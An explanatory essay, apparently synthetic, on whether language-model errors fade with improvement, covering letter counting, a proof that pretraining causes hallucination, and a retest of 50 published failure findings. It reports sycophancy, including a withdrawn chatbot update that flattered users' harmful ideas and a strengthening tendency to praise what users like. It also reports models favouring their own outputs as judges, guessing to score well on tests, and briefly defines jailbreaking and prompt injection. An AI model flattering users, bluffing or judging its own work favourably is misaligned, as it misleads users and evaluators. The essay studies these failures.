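# Will AI errors disappear as models improve, and do unexplained failures matter to users?

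## What is an AI error, and what makes one unexplained?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They all make mistakes, and some look odd because the same model does well on much harder tasks. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) records a standard example. In 2024, when people asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", most models answered "2". The right answer is 3, and the same models could discuss almost any subject in several languages.

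An AI error, broadly, is an output that falls short of a standard the people relying on it would accept. Nobody disputes the standard for counting letters, since one line of ordinary code can compute the answer. In other cases, such as how much praise from a chatbot is too much, people have to argue about the standard first.

### Why a model miscounts letters

Before any text reaches the model, a tokenizer cuts it into chunks and replaces each chunk with an identifying number. According to *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024), the tokenizer for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading chatbot model, splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". The model therefore receives three numbers, which contain no information about spelling. To count three r's, it must have learned during training that "st" contains no r, "raw" one and "berry"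 two, and it must then add these up.

Developers use tokens as a compromise between whole words and single letters. A model that predicted whole words would have to choose among an enormous number of them, in every language it handles, and a model that predicted single letters would need far more predictions, each requiring computation. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, builds tokens from character sequences that occur often, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Common text is therefore split into larger pieces. *SyntaxBench* (2026) gives an average of about 3.2 characters per token for English and about 1.9 for random strings. Models also split the same word differently. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), "antidisestablishmentarianism" becomes four to nine tokens, depending on the model.

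So a failure that baffled users had a known cause. ChatGPT counted the r's correctly if the user first asked it to list the letters in order and then asked how many r's were in the list. This workaround is weaker evidence for the token explanation than it looks, because it both puts the letters into the text one by one and breaks a single hard step into several easy ones.

Researchers who tested the token explanation found that it accounts for only part of the failure. Fu and colleagues had eight models count the letters in 10,000 words. Most models got more than half the words wrong, and GPT-4o, the best, got 17% wrong. Errors correlated only weakly with the number of tokens in a word (0.14 to 0.30, depending on the model) and much more strongly with the number of repeated letters (0.45 to 0.72). The models could generally identify which letters a word contained but went wrong when a letter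 appeared more than once. Uzan and Pinter (2025) found something similar in *CharBench*, which tested seven models on a far larger set of words. In counting tasks, the length of the word and the true count mattered more than how the tokenizer had split it. Longer tokens did go with more errors when models had to give a letter's position in a word.

These correlations don't rule out tokens as a cause. Every model in both studies worked on tokens, so neither study could show how a model would do without them. It seems quite possible that tokens make the task hard, while repeated letters determine which words models get wrong.

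In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) looked inside language models for the cause of letter-counting errors. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. At each layer, the team trained a simple classifier to read the letter count from the model's internal state. At the last token of the word, these classifiers were right more than 80% of the time in most layers, on words left out of their training, and they could recover the right count even when the model answered wrongly. The models' own accuracy was close to 33%, the rate expected from guessing among 1, 2 and 3. The team traced much of the loss of accuracy to components in the last layers, which shifted probability away from the correct count and towards a stock answer (one model nearly always answered "1").

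If that is right, the model had the information about the letters but failed to use it, rather than never having it. But a classifier's ability to extract a count doesn't prove that the model was in the process of using it. The team also studied only small open models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and required them to answer in one step.

### How developers make a model, and how they change it

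Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word across huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model learns what fluent language looks like and has to learn what is true indirectly. Developers then train the model further on feedback. People or automatic checks score its outputs, and training uses this score, called the reward signal, to make some outputs more likely and others less likely. The company then puts the model into a product, usually with a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives at the start of every conversation.

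Developers can improve on the result in two broad ways. Scaling means making the model larger and training it with more data and computation. Refinement covers everything else, including more training on feedback, filtering the data, and patching known faults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, found that developers had kept training larger models but had also made significant gains by letting systems spend more computation on intermediate steps before they answer, which counts as refinement.

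Scaling mostly helps a model learn regularities in text. OpenAI's example is that spelling errors disappear with scale because spelling follows consistent patterns, while a pet's birthday follows no pattern and stays unpredictable at any scale. Letter counting is harder to classify, since a model may spell "strawberry" perfectly and still miscount its r's. Larger models also did not always do better. GPT-4o beat its smaller version in both of the large studies, but the second-largest open model that Fu and colleagues tested did worst of all, and Datta and colleagues saw no improvement between the smaller models and ones up to four times the size.

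Another approach, refinement, changes how the model does the task. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model with intermediate reasoning steps, code-named "Strawberry", answered the question correctly, though it took around 22 seconds. But another refinement, training the small models to follow instructions, changed which stock answers they gave and left their accuracy near chance.

### Error rates and kinds of error

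People who ask whether AI errors are going away often confuse the error rate with the kinds of error models make. The error rate is the share of questions a model gets wrong. A kind of error is a pattern, such as miscounting letters or inventing references. The error rate can fall a long way while models still make the same kinds of error.

OpenAI gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its older model o4-mini answered 75% of them wrongly, and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini 26%. The newer model made fewer errors because it abstained more often, meaning it said that it did not know instead of guessing. Abstention rose from 1% to 52%. The newer model didn't know more, since its accuracy, the share of questions it got right, was slightly lower, at 22% against 24%. About two thirds of the hallucinations (plausible but false statements that a model presents as fact) were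 gone. The rest were the same kind of error as before and could mislead a user just as easily.

A model can learn to answer one question correctly and still fail on similar ones. By November 2025, the leading models could correctly count the r's in "strawberry". But *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) collects screenshots from that month in which ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini get slight variants wrong, including a "strawberry" misspelled with an extra r. It also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the original question. A few screenshots can't establish an error rate, and *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) reports that newer models have since mostly stopped miscounting letters. The screenshots do show that a correct answer to a famous question is poor evidence that a model will answer similar questions correctly.

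### Unexplained to whom?

People call a failure "unexplained" in three different situations. In the first, the user cannot see the cause, but somebody else knows it. In the second, the developer has not found the cause, or has found it and not published it, and outsiders usually cannot tell which. In the third, nobody can describe the mechanism, meaning the internal steps that led from the input to the wrong output.

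Only some of these situations applied to letter counting. In late 2024, an ordinary user who got "2" saw no reason for it in the answer. This is opacity: the person who needs the reasons for an output cannot see them. Anthropic, however, understood the problem well enough to patch it. Its *System Prompts*, a public archive of the instructions given to its Claude chatbots, includes a prompt from that period telling Claude Sonnet 3.5 that it could count letters accurately only by writing a number after each one. But nobody could yet explain the failure's inner workings. In December 2024, Fu and colleagues wrote that researchers lacked an understanding of why models struggle to count letters. Among the studies that followed theirs, the first detailed look at the mechanism came in 2026 and covered only small models.

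In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, because users complained that the chatbot raved about any idea they put to it, including harmful ones. This tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy. Vladimir Gubailovsky recounts in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026), an article for the Russian magazine TechInsider, that OpenAI then admitted it had relied too heavily on users' momentary likes and dislikes in training. Users could see the fault but didn't know its cause until OpenAI found and published it. Even then, an explanation of this kind leaves out what changed inside the model.

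An explanation can also cover a kind of error without covering a particular instance of it. OpenAI rejects the idea that hallucinations are a mysterious glitch and gives a statistical account of why models guess. When OpenAI researchers, including Adam Tauman Kalai, asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong. The account explains why the chatbot guessed, but not why it produced those three titles. Someone harmed by a particular answer may well want to know why the chatbot gave that one.

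### Two claims about odd failures

The strongest version of the optimistic claim is that odd failures are temporary faults of particular models. People notice and share these failures because they are odd. Once developers can reproduce a failure, they can train against it, and scaling removes others without anyone targeting them. None of this requires a theory of the cause. Letter counting supports the claim fairly well, since models largely stopped making this error while researchers were still debating the role of tokens.

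The pessimistic view is that failures without a known cause persist and so cannot be ruled out. Developers can fix only the failures somebody has noticed. If nobody knows what triggers a failure, nobody can list the inputs that would cause it, and passing a test shows only that the system handled the tested inputs correctly. Capable systems also still fail where people wouldn't think to look. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the February 2026 safety report describes systems that excel in complex settings but fail at simple tasks such as counting objects.

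The "so" in the pessimistic claim isn't justified, because a failure might be gone for good without anyone being able to show it. The optimist would then be right about the model, and the pessimist would still be right about how far to trust it. Knowing a cause doesn't guarantee a fix, either. The token explanation was circulating well before the variants stopped working. The two claims actually conflict over inputs that nobody has tested. The optimist's case is stronger if a fix carries over to unfamiliar variants and new oddities grow rarer with each generation of models. The pessimist's case is stronger if developers mostly repair the examples that became famous, or if each repair introduces a new fault.

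Whichever of them is right, how much a failure matters to users depends on what they use the system for. Someone who gets a wrong letter count can recount the letters in a few seconds. In a high-stakes deployment, a use in which one error can cause grave or irreversible harm, there may be no chance to check the answer or try again. A failure that is only a curiosity in letter counting could, at the same rate, be a reason not to use the system in a high-stakes deployment.

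Accuracy is the share of tasks or questions a system gets right. Because it is an average, it doesn't show how serious the errors are or whether users could have seen them coming. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably the system behaves, and how bad its failures are, measured apart from accuracy. Calibration is how closely the system's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. If a system is well calibrated, answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Two systems that are each right 95 times in 100 can differ in both reliability and calibration. One might make small mistakes on questions it has marked as doubtful, while the other might make serious mistakes with full confidence. Either could be used for casual questions, but a hospital would have good reason to insist on the first.

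## Which known failures have newer models outgrown?

Letter counting is a single failure, so its near disappearance is weak evidence about other failures. Queen and Zou, two researchers at Stanford University, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models that eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. These included both small and large models, and some had weights that anyone can download. According to Gubailovsky, the original papers came out between late 2022 and late 2025, so the oldest findings date from about the time ChatGPT first appeared.

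### How the study measured a fading failure

For each finding, Queen and Zou repeated the original set-up on the newer models. They fitted a trend line to the strength of the effect by model release date and took the line's value on 30 September 2026. They compared this value with the effect in the original paper to get a relative effect size, where 1 means the effect is as strong as the paper reported and 0 means it is gone. They classed a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect was left.

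An effect that has fallen to a fifth of its original size can still be large. In one of the original studies, from 2023, 55% of the references that ChatGPT supplied were fake. If the effect is the share of fake references, the finding would expire once the trend line fell to 11%. About one reference in nine would still be fake, and a student would probably not consider the problem solved.

Some of the findings are differences between two rates, which makes "expired" harder to interpret. For example, models gave more non-answers in Arabic than in English. That finding has expired, meaning the gap has mostly closed, but a model could close it by answering more often in Arabic or less often in English. A difference can also reverse. Earlier models preferred abstracts written by AI to abstracts written by people, and the fitted trend now shows the opposite preference.

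| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Miscounting letters; failing at arithmetic in bases other than ten; missing facts in the middle of long texts; inventing references; abandoning a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | Failing to combine two facts; losing track of instructions over several turns; inventing names of software packages; hallucinating in specialist subjects |
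| Persists | 8 | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 | Favouring its own output when acting as a judge; praising what the user already likes; choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

Of the 50 effects, 39 have at least weakened substantially. Gubailovsky reports that the findings that expired lasted about 16 months after publication on average. Models stopped reasoning too long about simple arithmetic within a month and a half after this problem was described, but a tendency to describe Black women stereotypically as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

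The 16-month average covers only failures that have already disappeared, so it understates how long a typical failure lasts. About 60% of the reported failures were still noticeable in new models two years after publication.

### Invented references

In their 2023 study of references, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and they tried to find every work it cited. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, these rarely invented references, but some other models still invented them. Stephen Turner, who discusses their work in his newsletter *Paired Ends*, describes the best current models' rate of invented references as at or approaching zero, and adds that any rate above zero is too high.

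This is better evidence of real improvement than the letter-counting result. A model can memorise that "strawberry" has three r's, but a literature review has no single answer to memorise. Even if the 2023 prompts were in its training data, the model would still have to produce works that exist. The result doesn't show whether models improved by learning about more papers or by citing fewer, more famous works. Checking that a work exists also won't catch a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't contain.

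Meanwhile, invented references were spreading through the scientific literature. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large online collections. The number of non-existent references rose sharply after researchers widely adopted language models. A conservative estimate for 2025 alone is 146,932 such references. Journals and the moderators of preprints (papers posted before peer review) caught only a fraction of them.

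Yin's count doesn't contradict the retest, because authors wrote the 2025 papers with models from that year or earlier. The retest also measures how often a model invents a reference when someone asks for a literature review, while Yin counts how many invented references ended up in papers. Yin's count therefore also depends on how many people use these models and how carefully they check the references. If models invented references a tenth as often but ten times as many authors relied on chatbots for them, papers would contain as many fakes as before.

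### What fades and what stays

Most of the expired findings are capability failures, where the task had a right answer and older models couldn't reach it. The weakened findings are more mixed. They include some limits in how models store and combine facts, such as the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned that A is B may fail to answer when asked what B is. They also include remaining social biases and two security problems: jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model out of its safety rules, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will process. A weaker effect is less reassuring for the security problems than for arithmetic, because an attacker can keep trying until something works.

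Preferences and judgements make up most of the 11 findings that have persisted or strengthened, but many other preferences have faded, so models have not improved only at tasks. Ten of the 50 findings concern models acting as judges, reviewers or raters. Three of those ten have persisted or strengthened, and the other seven have at least weakened. Five of the nine reasoning findings have expired, as have six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception.

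Two forms of sycophancy have moved in opposite directions. Older models often abandoned a correct answer when the user challenged it, and that effect has disappeared in newer models. But models also tend to praise a piece of work more if the user has said they like it, and that effect is now stronger than in the original paper. The headline claim of Gubailovsky's article, that models flatter users more and more, is therefore true of praise but not of sycophancy as a whole.

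A plausible reason for the split is that developers can automatically check whether a model has replaced a correct factual answer with a wrong one, and use the reward signal to discourage it, but they have no answer key for the quality of a user's poem. People may also like being praised, in which case training on their reactions would reward undeserved praise. OpenAI's explanation of its withdrawn GPT-4o update is consistent with this, although it concerned only one model, while Queen and Zou's trend covers many.

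Caving under pressure is another failure that newer models may have outgrown only on average. University of Arizona's *Study*, a news release about how chatbots respond to misinformed pressure and argument, covers seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All seven were easier to mislead on obscure topics, which suggests, according to the release, that more training data on a topic makes a model harder to mislead. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, but if the pattern still holds, caving will last longest on subjects about which little has been written, and a retest that uses common questions will miss it. Hallucination in specialist subjects, which has lessened but not disappeared, seems to follow a similar pattern.

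A user can't detect any of the three strengthened effects from a single answer. If someone asks for a random number between 1 and 10, 7 is a perfectly good answer, and the fault appears only when 7 turns up far too often over many requests. Users would have to compare many verdicts to see that a model favours its own writing as a judge, and show it the same text twice with different opinions to see that its praise follows theirs. By contrast, a model that miscounts letters in public gets corrected at once. This gives some support to the expectation that failures will become harder to spot, but three findings are very few, and two effects that faded, the gap between Arabic and English and the preference for AI-written abstracts, were also invisible in a single answer.

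### The case that failures will be fixed

The best argument for optimism is that very different kinds of failure faded within about four years. The 50 findings include miscounting letters, leaking private details from the summary of a meeting, and losing a fact in the middle of a long document, which have no obvious common cause. If letter counting is typical, users can expect a failure to become rarer even before anyone explains it.

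General ability has also risen quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents (models that do multi-step work with software tools) on real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 running at high effort, roughly 16 times the earlier rate.

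Programmers report similar jumps. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) identifies three points over the previous year when language models and coding agents became significantly more capable. One example is Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Anthropic said its testers thought tasks that had been nearly impossible for an earlier model a few weeks before were now within reach. A year later, Willison judges that this assessment held up.

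An optimist can add that much of the published evidence for AI failures concerns models that developers have since replaced. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared or tested language models. Of the 2026 publications whose newest tested model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after that successor's release. Slow peer review explains only part of the delay, since 80.6% of the journal articles that were out of date at publication were already out of date when the journal received them.

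Turner gives the example of a study published in PLOS One in April 2026, in which doctoral students consistently outperformed generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions. All the AI answers came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which is a limitation noted in the study. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes a case with more at stake. A team led by a Brown University researcher concluded that chatbot therapy could fall short of ethical standards, but many of the models it tested, which included GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku, were already outdated.

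But an old study can still be right. Gabashvili explicitly declines to treat the existence of a newer model as evidence that a finding is no longer valid, or even that the newer model does better on the same task. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, notes that a ranking of models by ability may be out of date after one new release, while a finding about whether students trust AI, or how a clinic works with it, can stay informative for much longer. The therapy result may or may not hold for current models, and until somebody repeats the test, its age is no reason to think they are safe.

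On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent's failure rate fell from 97.5% to 58.7%, so most projects still didn't meet the professional standard. Anthropic's comparison gives success rates of about 21% for two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so a client's results would depend heavily on the choice of model. The index doesn't separate odd failures from ordinary ones. An agent can raise its score by doing more projects well and still fail on the rest in ways no client would expect.

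### Scaling, patching or leaked questions

Even if we accept every verdict in the study, what it implies about other failures depends on why these ones faded. If scaling or some broad improvement in training removed them, the same process has probably been removing failures that nobody has written about. But if developers fixed them one at a time, the improvement may be limited to known failures.

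Queen and Zou's trend lines can't distinguish these explanations because they plot the effect against release date, and a developer may change several things between releases. These include the model's size, its training data, the feedback it learns from and the time it spends reasoning, as well as patches for known faults. Comparing small and large models from the same generation would help a little, but developers may train those differently too.

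This sample of 50 widely cited findings probably overstates how readily failures disappear, because these are among the failures developers were most likely to know about. Letter counting, for instance, got its own patch, though variants still tripped models up. The sample excludes unpublished failures, which are unlikely to disappear faster than the famous ones and may well disappear more slowly.

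Another problem with reusing the original prompts is that a published prompt can end up in the next model's training data, perhaps with the right answer beside it. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of progress. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI reported that some of the tests were flawed and that material from the benchmark had leaked into training. Its discussion of the leakage covers models from three developers, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The leakage happened within about 18 months of the benchmark's release, and many of the 50 findings had been public for longer than that.

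Some failures may also appear to shrink for purely statistical reasons. Papers often become famous for striking results, and striking results are more likely than dull ones to owe something to luck or to quirks of the model tested. Repeating the experiment on other models would then tend to show a smaller effect even if models hadn't improved. Queen and Zou ran reproduction checks, which should reduce this worry.

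Leakage explains little about invented references, for the reason given above. Publicity also isn't enough to get a failure fixed. Flattering praise became notorious in 2025 through the GPT-4o episode, but it has become stronger. Jailbreaking and prompt injection are famous too, and companies have commercial reasons to stop them, yet both have weakened without disappearing. General improvement probably explains much of the progress on capability failures, while patching and leakage make the trend look somewhat better than it is. Nobody can tell how much better from release dates alone. A more informative study would pair each famous prompt with newly written variants and include some obscure failures that developers had no particular reason to notice.

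### What the average hides

Queen and Zou point out that a finding can expire even if the effect remains strong in some individual models. For example, if 18 of the 20 models no longer show a failure at all and the other two show it at its original strength, with no trend over time, the average relative effect is 0.1. That is below the cut-off of 0.2, so the failure counts as expired even though nothing has improved for people who use either of those two models.

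People typically use whichever model their employer has bought or a website's help button connects to, and that model may be small, cheap or old. Some of the models in the reference test still invented works, so a student can't safely infer from the overall trend that their own chatbot has stopped inventing them.

Reiter (2026), in *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting*, sees little point in asking whether one obsolete model beats another, but thinks it well worth testing several models for shared behaviour. If all of them have the same problem, it may be generic and not the quirk of one system. By the same reasoning, a user can often switch models to avoid a failure that survives in only a few, but not one that nearly all of them share. For the 11 findings that persist or have strengthened, it would therefore help to know how evenly the effect is spread across the panel.

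### Forecasts from 2023

People made confident predictions about hallucinations well before there was much data. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, both expected the problem to be largely solved within about two years. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, expected it to persist.

Marcus was right about the timing. When the two years ran out in 2025, it was hard to call wrong answers or invented references a largely solved problem. One of OpenAI's newer models still answered about a quarter of the short factual questions in SimpleQA incorrectly that year, and Yin's estimate of nearly 147,000 invented references is for the same year.

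The optimists were closer to right about the direction of change. By the autumn of 2026, leading models rarely invented references on a task where ChatGPT had invented more than half of its references. This retest is strong evidence against Marcus's prediction that hallucinations would persist, if it meant that the rate would hardly change while developers kept building the same broad kind of system. He is still right if it meant only that some hallucinations would remain.

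Much of the disagreement about the forecast is over which hallucinations it covers. The best models have largely stopped inventing references, about a year later than optimists forecast. Invented software packages and false statements about specialist subjects have become less common, but Queen and Zou still found enough of both in newer models to class them as weakened rather than expired.

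## Why do language models state falsehoods, and can that be trained away?

In a September 2025 OpenAI paper, Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang prove that a model will state some falsehoods after pretraining alone, even if every sentence in its training text is true. They argue that later training doesn't eliminate these errors because developers care about tests that reward guessing.

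### Recognising a true statement and producing one

Suppose someone gives a model a mixture of statements. Half are valid and come from the training text, and half are plausible errors picked at random. The model has to say which are valid. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. OpenAI's proof treats a statement as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors. A model that misjudges many statements must also produce many errors when it writes:

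error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements misjudged) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, and δ (delta) is a measure of how far the model's output departs from its training text.

The proof has two parts, one for each kind of misjudged statement. The first kind is errors that the model accepted. Each has a probability above 1/E, so the model produces these errors more often than random picks from the list of errors would. The second kind is valid statements that the model rejected. Suppose these make up 10% of the training text, and 10% of the model's output also consists of statements with a probability of 1/E or less. Valid statements within that 10% can make up at most V/E of all output, so the rest of the 10% must be errors. The factor of 2 arises because valid statements and errors each make up only half of the test.

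The bound is informative only when the two subtracted terms are small. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about 0.5%. For a yes-or-no question V/E is so large that the bound is uninformative, and a separate theorem covers multiple choice. The proof also assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, which favours the model, since real text contains many and a model may repeat them.

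The most important condition is the one on δ, the gap between the share of the model's output and the share of the training text that lie above the cut-off. Keeping δ small is a weak form of calibration, because the two shares have to match at only one point. Pretraining tends to push δ towards zero, because when the gap is large, scaling all the above-cut-off probabilities by a common factor improves the model's fit to the text. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after further training on feedback. If a model has a δ near zero and misjudges 10% of birthday claims, at least 19.5% of its birthday answers will be wrong.

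A model may misjudge statements for several reasons, and better models remove some of them. The paper gives the example of the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If "he" and "she" are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. A model that uses the whole sentence does not have this problem. The paper puts letter counting in the same category, since the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" correctly and DeepSeek-V3 did not.

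### Facts that appear only once

A better model can't work out a stranger's birthday, because nothing else in the text predicts it. For facts like this, the paper replaces the misjudged share with the singleton rate, which a developer could calculate. This is the number of facts that appear exactly once in training, divided by the total number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, OpenAI expects a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

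A model could memorise the birthdays that its training text mentions only once. Their number matters because it gives an estimate of how many birthdays are missing altogether, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a text has 100 million mentions of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, then about 20% of further examples from the same source would concern people whose birthdays hadn't come up before. The model has no information about these people, and if it imitates text that mostly states dates, it will state a date.

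The exact theorem subtracts a few terms from the singleton rate. With N training examples, the bound holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18%. With a million examples it drops to about 8%, so "at least 20%" is an approximation for very large amounts of text. The paper also describes a learning method whose error rate is close to this minimum, so nobody can raise the minimum much without adding assumptions.

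The theorem covers any method of learning from those N examples, so making the model larger doesn't help. More text helps only if it lowers the singleton rate, and new text tends to introduce more obscure people as well as repeat known ones. This fits Queen and Zou's finding that hallucination in specialist subjects has declined but not disappeared. But the theorem assumes facts with no pattern at all, and most facts are more predictable than a birthday. A model can often narrow down where a chemist trained or which journal published a paper, and on such questions it may do better than the bound.

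### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. The theorem allows this because the model's output is nothing like the training text, which makes δ very large. A more useful exception is a program that answers what it can using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Training after pretraining can move a model in this direction, so OpenAI holds that hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models.

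"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the hallucinations that persist to the way models are tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than abstaining. Of ten popular tests examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its marking scheme might still rank an abstention below a passable answer that contains a hallucination. Developers compete on these tests, where a model that guesses when unsure scores higher than one that knows the same things but abstains.

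The proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model the penalty. The instructions set a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1−p) × t/(1−t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

With t = 0.5, the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, so a model that is 60% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 40% sure loses 0.2. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure loses 1 point on average (0.8 − 1.8), and one that is 95% sure gains 0.5 (0.95 − 0.45). With t = 0.75, the formula gives a penalty of 3 points, and the paper's figure of 2 appears to be a mistake.

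The rule reverses the ranking of the two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, where the older o4-mini was slightly more accurate but gave far more wrong answers. Over 100 questions with t = 0.5, o4-mini would score −51 (24 right, 75 wrong) and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 (22 right, 26 wrong). With t = 0.9, the scores would be −651 and −212. At either threshold, both models would have done better by always answering "I don't know", although they might have abstained more if the instructions had included the penalty.

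"Why Language Models Hallucinate" recommends building the rule into established tests, because a few specialised hallucination tests will not outweigh the many that reward bluffing. Stating the threshold, t, also lets testers vary it and check whether a model answers less often and more accurately as the penalty for a mistake rises.

This part of the paper argues from incentives and is less secure than the theorem. It doesn't establish how much of the guessing in current models comes from competing on tests and how much from other causes, such as users who prefer a definite answer. Refinement can also increase hallucination, as it did with OpenAI's o3, which hallucinated more than its predecessor. And the rule works only as well as a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 95% sure of a falsehood will state it under any threshold below 95%. Even a perfectly calibrated model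 that answers only when it is at least 90% sure can be wrong in up to one answer in ten.

### Do other proofs show that hallucination is inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), by Ziwei Xu and colleagues, is an earlier and better-known result with a much more sweeping title. Its proof treats the truth as a function that assigns a correct output to every possible input, and counts a model as hallucinating if any of its outputs differs from the function's. The proof then uses diagonalisation, a standard technique in logic. It goes down a list of models and, for each one, picks a new input and defines the correct output as something the model doesn't give, so every model on the list hallucinates.

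This result tells a user little about real questions. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, calls such results existence proofs, which show that failure must occur but not how much to expect on a given task. The prover also constructs the truth function to defeat the models, so the proof doesn't imply that any model must be wrong about birthdays or drug doses.

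The proof counts "I don't know" as a mismatch wherever the truth function gives something else, and only for that reason does it cover a model that abstains. OpenAI's database-and-calculator program therefore hallucinates by Xu's definition but never by OpenAI's. The two claims don't contradict each other because the definitions differ, and for most users a refusal is very different from a confident falsehood. The proof still applies if a fixed database is added to the model, since the two together are one program that could be on the list. It would not cover a tool that could consult the truth function itself.

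Majumdar's own result, from July 2026, limits how much of the right answer a model can work out from its input. He defines a task's reliability ceiling as the fraction of the uncertainty about the correct output that the input removes. Suppose four answers are equally likely before anyone reads the prompt, and the prompt rules out two. Uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1, so the ceiling is 0.5. No model of any size can exceed the ceiling, because processing a prompt can lose information about the answer but never add any.

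The ceiling can move, though. Majumdar divides the shortfall into a part due to information that exists but is missing from the prompt, and a part due to matters of taste that have no fixed answer. Retrieval (fetching relevant documents and adding them to the prompt), calculators and clarifying questions supply missing information and so raise the ceiling, in principle to 1 for factual questions. Creative writing keeps a permanent gap. A model that often answers "I don't know" falls well short of the ceiling, because that response carries no information about the answer, but it avoids stating anything false when it abstains.

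Majumdar's proof assumes that the model's internal state depends on the missing information only through the prompt. That seems right for an ambiguous question, where the model has no other information about which library the user means. He also counts world knowledge as missing from the prompt, but the assumption is more doubtful there because training has already stored many facts in the model. The ceiling therefore seems to apply better to vague requests than to clear questions about well-documented facts.

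Search alone will not eliminate hallucinations. OpenAI cites several studies in which search reduced them, but points out that when a search finds nothing useful, ordinary grading still rewards guessing. Search also doesn't help with mistakes such as miscounting letters, where the prompt already contains the necessary information.

These proofs don't rule out a model that states very few falsehoods, but they do imply a tradeoff. The paper by Kalai and colleagues cites two further theoretical results, by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, on models that go beyond repeating their training data. For broad classes of languages, such a model must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

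### How often current models hallucinate

Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company, runs a benchmark that lets models abstain. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 economically relevant topics, measuring both what a model could recall and whether it recognised the gaps in its knowledge. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions and doesn't allow tools such as web search, according to Artificial Analysis's published methodology. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is OpenAI's proposed rule with t = 0.5.

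In November 2026 the press reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' results page for the benchmark behind this figure, defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including abstentions and partly right answers. So of the questions that Carbon failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to about 4% and mostly abstained on the rest. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, incorrectly described the model as hallucinating 4.2% of the time on factual questions.

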